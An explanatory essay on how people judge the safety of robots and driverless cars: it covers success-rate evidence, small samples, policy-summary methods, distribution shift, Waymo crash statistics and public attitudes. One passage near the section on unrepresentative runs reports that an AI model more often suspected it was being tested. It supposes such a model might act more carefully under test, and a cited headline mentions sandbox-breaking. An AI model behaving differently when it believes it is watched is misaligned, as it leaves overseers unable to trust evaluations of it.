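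Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred people's predictions instead of asking for them. Those who agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed were counted as predicting success, and those who disagreed or were neutral as predicting failure. A cautious person looking at a 60% success rate might reasonably have chosen "neutral". Still, the other three kinds of information made people feel better informed but did not make their predictions measurably more accurate.

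When people expressed the highest confidence, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%, which the researchers think may be a sign of poor calibration. People may also have taken the percentages too literally. Succeeding in 80 of 100 trials is much stronger evidence of an 80% success rate than succeeding in 4 of 5. The study can't show whether people notice this difference, because no task had more than 12 trials.

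After the study, 79% of people agreed that the estimated success rate was useful, and 84% said the same of the success rate on a similar task. Fewer found descriptions of failures useful (63% for estimated failures and 71% for actual ones). But when asked what else they would like to know, many asked how often failures happen, how bad they can be and whether the robot can recover.

A success rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. The robot closed the oven door in four runs out of five, and a typical failure left the door open. It also moved a pot from the stove to the sink in four runs out of five, but a typical failure pushed the pot towards the edge of the stove. Both tasks have a success rate of 80%, but only the second kind of failure could scald someone. A person who wants to know whether the robot is safe needs a description of the failures as well as the success rate.

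The researchers also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm try to put soup cans on a shelf, and it usually succeeded. They too found all four kinds of information useful, but their concerns about failure were more concrete. One wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried that a dropped can would break a ceramic floor. Fourteen people are too few to show whether being near the robot changed what they wanted to know.

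### Rare failures, described and experienced

A written warning and a series of uneventful runs can lead people to opposite conclusions about the same risk. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while a doctor has given the vaccine to many children and probably never seen a seizure.

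In a test of the effect, 100 students chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each press drew a random outcome from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. The table gives the share who chose the riskier option in three of the six problems. About 25 students in each group faced each problem.

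| Riskier option | Safer option | Chose it from a description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |

The second row most resembles an unsafe robot. Twice as many people accepted a small chance of a large loss when they had learned about it by sampling. In the third row, the rare event was a prize, and people who sampled were less interested in it.

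Prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice, describes such behaviour with decision weights. It multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight that can differ from the outcome's probability. People who read about a rare event choose as if its weight were larger than its probability, but Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn about it from experience choose as if its weight were smaller than its probability.

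Small samples again explain much of this. The students typically drew only 15 times in total from the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. To adapt the paper's illustration, suppose 1,000 people each watch 20 runs of a policy that fails 10% of the time. About 285 will see exactly two failures, which is the right proportion, 323 will see more, and 392 will see one or none. More people therefore see too few failures than too many, even though the average across all 1,000 is correct.

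Researchers disagree about whether such unrepresentative samples fully explain the gap. Fox and Hadar suggested that they do, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond the effect of these samples. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, regard the gap as well established but its causes as unclear. When they tested each cause separately in their own experiment, only unrepresentative samples had a significant effect. A further analysis, which depended on a model of how people choose, did not rule out a smaller gap without such samples.

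If users misjudge a robot only because they have seen too few runs, a developer could fix the problem by giving them the full record, including the failures they happened to miss. The full record may not be enough if people also give too little weight to failures they have seen.

Using a robot every day also differs from pressing buttons before a single choice. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes experiments in which people learn from every draw and each draw counts towards their winnings, which is closer to owning a robot. In one, by Barron and Erev, 63% chose the first gamble in the table, compared with 20% in an older study where people read a description of it. People who use a robot every day may also check it less after a long run of successes.

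Written information can make people less cautious. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) cites field studies in which summaries of a rare hazard's frequency led people to take more risks. A developer that published a monthly report of "no injuries" might therefore make its users bolder, even if the report was accurate.

The evidence from automated systems is less direct. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), information about the risks of automated vehicles affected people's initial trust. After people had experienced some drives, the information had no significant direct effect on their trust, which depended most on whether the vehicle had performed reliably. This fits the idea that experience can outweigh a warning, but the drives were short and the study measured trust, not perceived safety.

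Other experiments found that people react strongly to failures they see. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that an automated system's failures reduced trust more than its successes increased it, even when 12 of 40 trials were failures. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people watched 20 driving videos in a row. Their trust differed sharply between a video with a failure and the good videos just before and after it, so the effect of a single failure seems to have faded quickly.

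These results don't contradict the research on gambles, because a failure can strongly affect the people who see it and have no effect on the larger number who don't. But 12 failures in 40 trials are not rare, and none of these three experiments compared people who read about a rare failure with people who had to discover it. Applying the gambling results to robots is reasonable, but it is still an extrapolation.

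### Critical states

If people can watch only a few runs, a developer could choose the most informative ones. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people the moments when the policy's choice of action matters most. For example, whether a car speeds up slightly or slows down matters far more when the car in front brakes hard than on an empty motorway.

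Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

where *t* is a threshold. Suppose a car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. On an empty road the three values might be 9, 10 and 10, so the difference is 0.3. Behind a braking car they might be 8, −40 and −50, and the difference is 35.

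A second definition of a critical state uses only the policy's choices. The researchers trained their policies with an algorithm that rewards acting at random wherever this barely hurts performance. Such a policy should become predictable only when its choice matters, so a state is critical if the randomness (entropy) of the policy's actions there falls below a threshold. In practice, the first definition was more reliable.

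The first study tested how people respond to different kinds of mistake, using the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Each of the 72 participants saw either a set of critical states or a statement that the policy wins 95% of its games. People trusted the policy much less when one of the states showed it making a wrong move. Trust ratings did not fall when the set left out a situation that should have been critical, but people became slightly more inclined to take control.

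A summary of a robot's critical moments can leave out dangers the robot hasn't learned to recognize, which is a serious weakness for safety. For example, a kitchen robot that hasn't learned that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together would not treat mixing them as a critical moment, so the summary would not show it, and the user would have to notice the omission.

The second study used two learned policies that steered a car past slower traffic. Policy A crashed about once every 700 time steps. Policy B had less training, crashed about once every 640 and failed in a few simple situations that A could handle. The researchers divided 60 people into three groups. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw ten random states and the third saw a one-minute recording. Each person then said how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations.

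People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A. The other two groups did not distinguish the policies in this way. So seeing the critical states improved judgement, although that group's trust ratings for the two policies differed only slightly, and not statistically significantly.

But the critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy. It is hard to tell whether this was an improvement, because B crashed only about 9% more often than A, and many of the crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The study shows that people could rank the policies better, but not that their trust was well calibrated, since they could rank the two correctly and still trust both too much.

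Huang and colleagues do not settle what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that such a policy would fail in situations outside its training. If so, a strange critical state would reveal a problem that the success rate does not show.

### Highlights of an agent's behaviour

A critical state is a single moment, and people may not understand it without seeing what came before. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects short clips instead. Its algorithm measures the importance of a state by subtracting the worst *Q* value from the best. In the car example, this gives 1 for the empty road and 58 for the emergency. The algorithm goes through a series of simulated runs and keeps a fixed number of clips, replacing the least important clip whenever it finds a more important one.

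The test of the clip-choosing algorithm used three computer players of a Pac-Man game, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two players at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus each time they picked the better one. Each summary had five clips, which were either chosen by the algorithm, chosen at random, or taken from the start of the player's games. The last kind showed roughly what a person would see if they watched until they ran out of time.

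When people saw the algorithm's clips, their odds of choosing the better player were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with the first clips. The first clips were most misleading when people compared the best player with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. The best player took more risks early in the game, and people thought it was about to lose. Someone who watches the first few minutes of a robot's work could similarly underrate or overrate the robot.

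When people compared the player trained on 400 games with the one trained on 2,000, they were significantly more accurate with clips chosen by the algorithm than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out.

A second version of the algorithm avoids choosing clips that resemble one another. In an experiment with 48 people, it raised both accuracy and confidence on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker players. On the easiest comparison, it raised confidence without a significant gain in accuracy. People were comparing Pac-Man players, whose scores measure skill, so the results provide little evidence of whether people could spot a rare and dangerous mistake.

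HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as one in a user study. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups it with critical states as ways of summarising a policy. Both methods usually rely on the policy's own estimates of which states matter, and a poorly trained policy may have poor estimates. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability may act alike in their most important states, so their highlights may look the same.

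Highlights also don't show how often anything happens. An emergency that comes up once in a thousand runs may fill a fifth of the summary. People are therefore more likely to see the policy's rare behaviour, but they could overestimate how often it occurs. Amir and Amir say a summary should show how likely each situation is.

### Showing risk directly

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, separate a policy's pursuit of its task from its avoidance of harm. They train one estimate of the reward the policy can expect after each action and another of the cost of breaking safety rules. The second is

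*Q*_risk(*s*, *a*) = expected value of Σ *γ*ᵗ *c*ₜ

where *c*ₜ is the cost of any safety violation *t* steps later, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to violations further in the future.

The policy is then drawn as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states with its average task and risk values, and each arrow is an action with the probability that it leads to the next node. Labels show which actions were chosen by a safety filter or a separate safety policy, if one is used. A viewer can follow the arrows from the start to the goal and see where the risk rises.

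The researchers tested this with 270 people and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker sometimes forced the agent to take bad actions. One group of 90 people saw only the task and risk values at the riskiest moments, another saw a plain graph of the whole policy, and a third saw the xSRL graph, which combines the two. People answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. They also judged which of two agents was safer, one with protection against the attack and one without. The last two rows of the table are averages over the three kinds of protection in the study.

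| | Values only | Plain graph | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unprotected agents | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers, protected agents | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Chose the safer agent | 70% | 84% | 81% |
| Rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 | 61% | 50% | 54% |

Both graphs worked better than the values alone, but adding risk values to the graph made little difference. There was no gain for the unprotected agents, which people most need to understand. The people who saw only the values chose the safer agent least often and were the most confident. With one kind of protection, only 40% of them chose the safer agent, below the 50% expected by chance.

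The experiment also can't show that any explanation was better than none, because every participant received one. They all watched videos in which the agent failed under attack without protection and succeeded with it, which gave them a strong hint that the protected agent was safer.

An explanation also has to match the policy. Shefin and colleagues checked how often the xSRL graph predicted the agent's actual action. It was right 63% of the time without an attack, but only about a third of the time for the protected agents under attack. People who studied such a graph carefully could form a clear but wrong idea of what the agent would do.

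### When the runs are not typical

All the intervals above assume that future runs will resemble the observed ones. Suppose a share *w* of a robot's future work takes place in conditions that nobody tested. Its overall failure rate is then

(1 − *w*) × *p*(tested conditions) + *w* × *p*(untested conditions)

Twenty daylight runs without a failure put an upper limit of 14% on the robot's failure rate in daylight, but they don't limit its failure rate in poor light. If a tenth of the work takes place in poor light and the robot fails half the time there, those failures add 5 percentage points to the overall rate, which more daylight runs would not reveal.

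*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple task, "put carrot on plate", and sorts the ways it can change into 22 types. Some changes affect what the robot sees, such as the lighting or the camera's position. Others affect the instruction, such as saying "the orange object" instead of "carrot". Others affect the movement the task requires, and these may be invisible, such as a heavier object or a more slippery surface.

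They ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering 14 of these types. Open-source models often had trouble when the meaning of the instruction changed, even though they had learned from huge amounts of internet text. An observer could easily miss this weakness, because a person who understands "carrot" will usually understand "the orange object" too. After watching the robot obey the first instruction, the observer has little reason to doubt that it will obey the second.

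Tasks that look alike to people can also have very different results. In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, three members of their laboratory chose the most similar task for each of the 16, based on the skills involved. They matched moving a can of soup to the refrigerator with moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The robot succeeded in four of five runs with the soup and one of five with the tea. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but someone who relied on the soup result would have been far too confident in the robot's handling of the tea. Nineteen participants said the value of a related result depended on how similar the tasks were, but that similarity is hard for a user to judge.

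A demonstration of one step makes a longer job look safer than it is. Even if an error at one step doesn't affect the next, a robot that completes each step 98% of the time will complete ten in a row only 82% of the time. A small error can also put the robot in a position that its training data did not cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists these compounding errors and changed conditions as causes of failure in learned policies after deployment.

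Publicity videos are an even worse sample because someone chose which runs to show. A policy that fails half the time will produce five successful clips in about ten attempts.

Testing can itself make a software agent's runs unrepresentative. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which the company says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If a model acts more carefully when it suspects a test, a thousand clean test runs may be little evidence of how it behaves when it believes the work is real.

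## Public opinion of driverless cars and their crash record

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, which gives people far more evidence than the 20 runs from which they might judge a kitchen robot. Most Americans are still uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless taxi. Their discomfort is mistaken only if the crash record is reliable and covers the dangers they have in mind.

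### The crash record

Teoh and colleagues' study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, is the most careful independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It began with crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to federal regulators from 2021 to 2024.

Raw crash counts would make driverless cars look much worse than they are, because robotaxi companies have had to report minor crashes that human drivers generally don't. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported. For most of the study period, a robotaxi company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

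The researchers first removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off and incidents that weren't crashes, which left 736 crashes. They then kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This included any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 159 remaining crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of which had no human supervising them.

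Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had about 4 per million, so they would have had roughly 200 crashes over the same distance. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 is compatible with a long-run average of 49 to 82, so chance alone could move the reduction to between about 59% and 75%.

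The filtering could have introduced more error than chance did. But to erase the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard about 136 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept. The reduction was also larger, at 81%, for crashes that injured someone.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (roughly 183 instead of 1,024) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

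Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are also down by 82%, with no such correction, so underreporting adjustments can't explain most of the difference. The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count of 3 could rise.

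The two sets of figures differ a good deal between cities:

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 (IIHS) | Crashes with an injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The IIHS figure for Austin comes from a small sample, because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The two columns cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often the busier and more dangerous parts. That adjustment is reasonable, but it means the San Francisco result may depend heavily on which human drivers the analyst chooses for comparison.

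A review of individual crashes also favours Waymo. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) examines the company's accounts of 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting another vehicle or a person in circumstances where the Waymo might have been partly to blame. In that crash, in Santa Monica, the Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before striking a child near a school. However, Waymo wrote these accounts itself, and a few of the rear-end crashes may have happened because its car braked unnecessarily.

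### Why deaths are too rare to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for one. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many would be enough in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. By the rule of three, using miles instead of runs, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of the report.

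Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in this calculation. Cars with the 2013 human death rate would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, practically the same as the human rate, so even that record would only just suggest that they are no deadlier than average. With one death, the bound would rise to 1.75. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about 21% of the time.

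It takes more miles to show that a fleet is safer by some definite amount. If *λ*₀ is the human death rate and *λ* is the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles, *n*, is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, *n* is 11.3 billion miles. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months. At that pace, Waymo would need about 65 years to drive 11.3 billion miles.

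A large improvement could be detected much sooner. If driverless cars prevent 80% of deaths, detecting the improvement would take about 580 million miles, which Waymo could reach in about two years. That figure comes from an exact version of the test, because the formula is unreliable when deaths are very few. Injuries are common enough to compare already, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take only 161 million miles.

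These calculations treat miles driven as the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and that these should count too. The contributor accepts that strong claims would still be hard to prove, because the final confidence in a car's safety depends heavily on how much confidence the precautions deserved.

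The choice of human death rate also matters. The figure of 1.09 includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets. A simple count of deaths can mislead too. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas that police say another car started. A simple count would still include it as a death in a crash involving a driverless car.

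### What people think of driverless cars

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Another 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are also uncomfortable, although they tend to believe that driverless cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

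People's comfort with driverless cars depends on more than crash risk, so a University of Southern California survey is more informative about safety. It covered 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey.

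Of the same people, 23% thought driverless cars were safe from harassment or crime, while 17% thought so of Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. The lack of a driver can therefore reassure people or worry them, depending on which danger they are thinking of.

The USC researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted the technology or expected other drivers to react badly to it. Crash reports give some support to the second worry, since other drivers hit Waymos far more often than Waymos hit them. But a passenger in an ordinary taxi faces the same drivers, and Waymo's figures count every crash, regardless of who caused it.

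Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* describes a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers and vehicle fleets. In that survey, 61% were not comfortable riding without a human driver, and 64% wanted an automated car to be "significantly safer" than a person. About a fifth had ridden in a robotaxi, four times the share in Pew's survey. Cox may have reached more people who are interested in cars or live where robotaxis operate, so Pew, a non-profit research group with a nationally representative panel, gives a better picture of the country. Cox also has a commercial interest in the car market, unlike Pew and USC.

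### What a ride changes

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more positive about them than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. In Cox's survey, 83% of riders said their opinion of automated vehicles had improved after the ride.

However, people who were already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to choose to ride in one. Pew's figures imply that about 30% of very comfortable people have taken a ride, compared with about 3% of other people, but this gap could arise either because rides make people comfortable or because comfortable people take rides. Cox asked riders whether their views had changed, which is better evidence of an effect. But riders may misremember what they used to think, and the question excludes people who were too frightened to try a ride.

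Even if a ride reassures people, it gives them almost no evidence about how often the cars crash. A five-mile trip has about one chance in 300,000 of involving a crash with an injury at Waymo's rate, and one in 53,000 at the human rate. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still complete more than 99.9% of such trips without an injury.

Passengers can learn whether a car brakes smoothly and how it behaves around pedestrians, which may have some connection to its crash rate. A pleasant ride in a Waymo moves people's opinion of its safety closer to its crash record, but an equally smooth ride in an unsafe car would move their opinion further from that car's record.

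### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues showed that people judge a technology's risk by more than the number of people it kills. They consider it riskier if it is new or poorly understood, or if they dread it. Dread is more likely when people have no control over the technology or when it could kill many of them at once. A driverless car is new, and its passengers can't steer or brake. It can't kill hundreds of people in one crash as an airliner can, but thousands of cars run the same software and could all make the same mistake.

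Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, tested part of this explanation. They told 292 students in China to imagine taking a taxi. Half read that its driver had the average safety record of all human drivers, and the other half read that the taxi was a self-driving car with the same record. The students then rated their fear, dread and trust, and how acceptable they found the risk.

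In this experiment and a follow-up, people found the same risk less acceptable in a self-driving car. Lower trust, rather than greater fear, statistically accounted for this. Fear did help explain why people in the follow-up were less willing to ride. It may therefore keep some people from riding in a self-driving car even if they would accept the risk in principle.

Trust is not a fully satisfying explanation, because people rated their trust in the car's driving after reading how safely it drove. A low rating may therefore mean that they doubted the safety figures. If so, a company wouldn't persuade them just by repeating those figures.

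### Comparing the car with oneself

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied how people's opinion of their own driving affects how safe they need a self-driving car to be. They asked a representative sample of Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer among the 1,745 people in the analysis was 66%. Only 11% of these people would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

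People who thought they were very safe drivers demanded more safety from driverless cars. Those who thought they would avoid more than half of all accidents themselves had about a quarter the odds of other people of accepting a car that would avoid half. The link was weaker in a second survey, which asked people how they ranked among drivers instead of how many accidents they would avoid. In that survey, the odds were a little over half as high. Part of the link could also come from how people use sliders, because they gave both answers on the same kind of slider and some may drag any slider far to the right.

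People who think they drive more safely than average can be right. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the rest average 44% fewer crashes per driver than the overall mean. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so someone who never drives drunk has good reason to expect a lower risk than average. But most people can't be safer than the median driver, and people also overrated themselves in the second survey, where the question was about rank.

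By their own account, then, about half of the respondents drive roughly as safely as Waymo's cars, which IIHS found had 68% fewer crashes than average. They would expect little safety benefit from riding in one. That doesn't explain why someone would find the ride frightening, since the same people presumably feel safe when they drive.

Shariff and colleagues also found some reluctance unrelated to people's own driving. They asked half the sample about an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record instead of a self-driving car. People were more willing to accept the human driver than the car when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. The researchers then tried to correct people's inflated opinion of their own driving, and describe such biases as stubbornly hard to overcome.

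### How safe is safe enough

People asked directly how much safer a self-driving car must be are prone to pick a large round number. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used a less direct method with 499 people in China. One group judged whether various death rates would be acceptable with human drivers, and another judged the same rates with self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable.

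Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and got a similar result for deaths. They also calculated the ratios for lesser harms. A reduction in crashes can be expressed as the same kind of ratio. For example, a car with 81% fewer crashes than human drivers has 19 crashes for every 100 of theirs, so it is 100/19 = 5.3 times as safe.

| Harm | Times as safe people required (South Korea, China) | Times as safe Waymo's cars have been |
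|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.1 (all police-reportable crashes, IIHS) |
| Injury | 4.0, 2.4 | 5.3 (IIHS), 5.6 (Waymo) |
| Death | 5.5, 4.7 | Not yet known |

Waymo's injury record is already better than people in both countries required. The comparison is rough, because Americans might set a different standard and the surveys expressed risk as victims per head of population instead of crashes per mile. But it suggests that excessive demands are not the main obstacle to acceptance. If Americans want about the same margin of safety, much of their discomfort must come from not knowing the record, not believing it, or worrying about something it doesn't cover. A survey that measured people's comfort before and after showing them the crash figures would help separate these explanations.

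People's stated limits also poorly predict the risk they will tolerate. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept no more than 10 deaths a year per million people from human driving. The country's actual rate was 85, but they still travel by road because they need to. In the 2019 survey, half the respondents also wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one, which may likewise be more a hope than a condition for riding.

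A later RAND report, which Shariff and colleagues describe, estimated that allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner, and driving more miles would help them improve faster. Liu, Wang and Vincent object that cars only slightly safer than people would still crash often, and the resulting public backlash could delay the technology. The RAND estimate depends on people continuing to use the cars after the first well-publicised deaths.

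### News of single failures

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Videos of stranded cars spread on social media. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) points out that nobody was hurt and that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and those deaths rarely make national news.

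Crash counts can mislead in the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while the crash rate per million miles fell. Someone following the local news would have heard about more crashes and could easily have concluded that the cars were getting worse.

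Such reports plausibly make people more afraid, because they can give a failure they hear about more weight than its frequency warrants. But these cases are only illustrations and don't show how much of the public's discomfort comes from the news.

The blackout was also a real failure. Hundreds of robotaxis stopped and waited for instructions, which human drivers don't do in a power cut. Stationary cars can block an ambulance, and a crash rate doesn't include the harm to a patient who reaches hospital late. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes San Francisco officials' anger at robotaxis that repeatedly got in the way of emergency vehicles.

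### When caution is reasonable

Pew asked about "a driverless car", not specifically a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Tesla also redacts most of the important details from its crash reports, according to Understanding AI. There is therefore no crash rate to show that people are wrong to be wary of these other companies' cars.

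Cruise shows that one company's crash record can't be used to judge another company's cars. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked and stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise later lost its California permits to operate without a human driver.

Waymo's comparison of its record with that of human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few freeway miles. It began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped the service in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled its fleet in June to change the software, and returned to freeways in July. The company's recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering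 closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

The changes did not fix the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

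Both sides can be right, because nobody was hit in these incidents and so they don't affect the crash figures. But even if one incursion in 50 injured someone, there would be about a 74% chance of no injuries in 15 incursions. Workers in a closed lane have little protection from a car that doesn't recognise the closure, and crashes at freeway speeds are more severe. An injury rate from city streets doesn't measure how often such a car would hit someone.

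The incidents also differ from most human errors because a fault in software shared by a whole fleet can cause three cars to misread a row of cones in the same way on the same day. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), a passenger describes a ride in May in which the car sped up among construction signs while police chased it. He told his fiancée that they were going to die. The car didn't crash, but his fear was reasonable because it was not handling the road correctly.

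None of this makes Waymo's cars more dangerous on city streets, where they have a strong safety record and still operate in California. Someone who drives home tired rather than take a Waymo across town is probably choosing the greater risk, but people had much better reason to refuse one on the freeway in October 2026.

Some people, including Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, want a stricter standard for driverless cars regardless of their crash record (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). One argument is that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with an experiment, and no driver is present to take the blame. California has begun to address this with new rules that let the police cite the company when its car breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous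 Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

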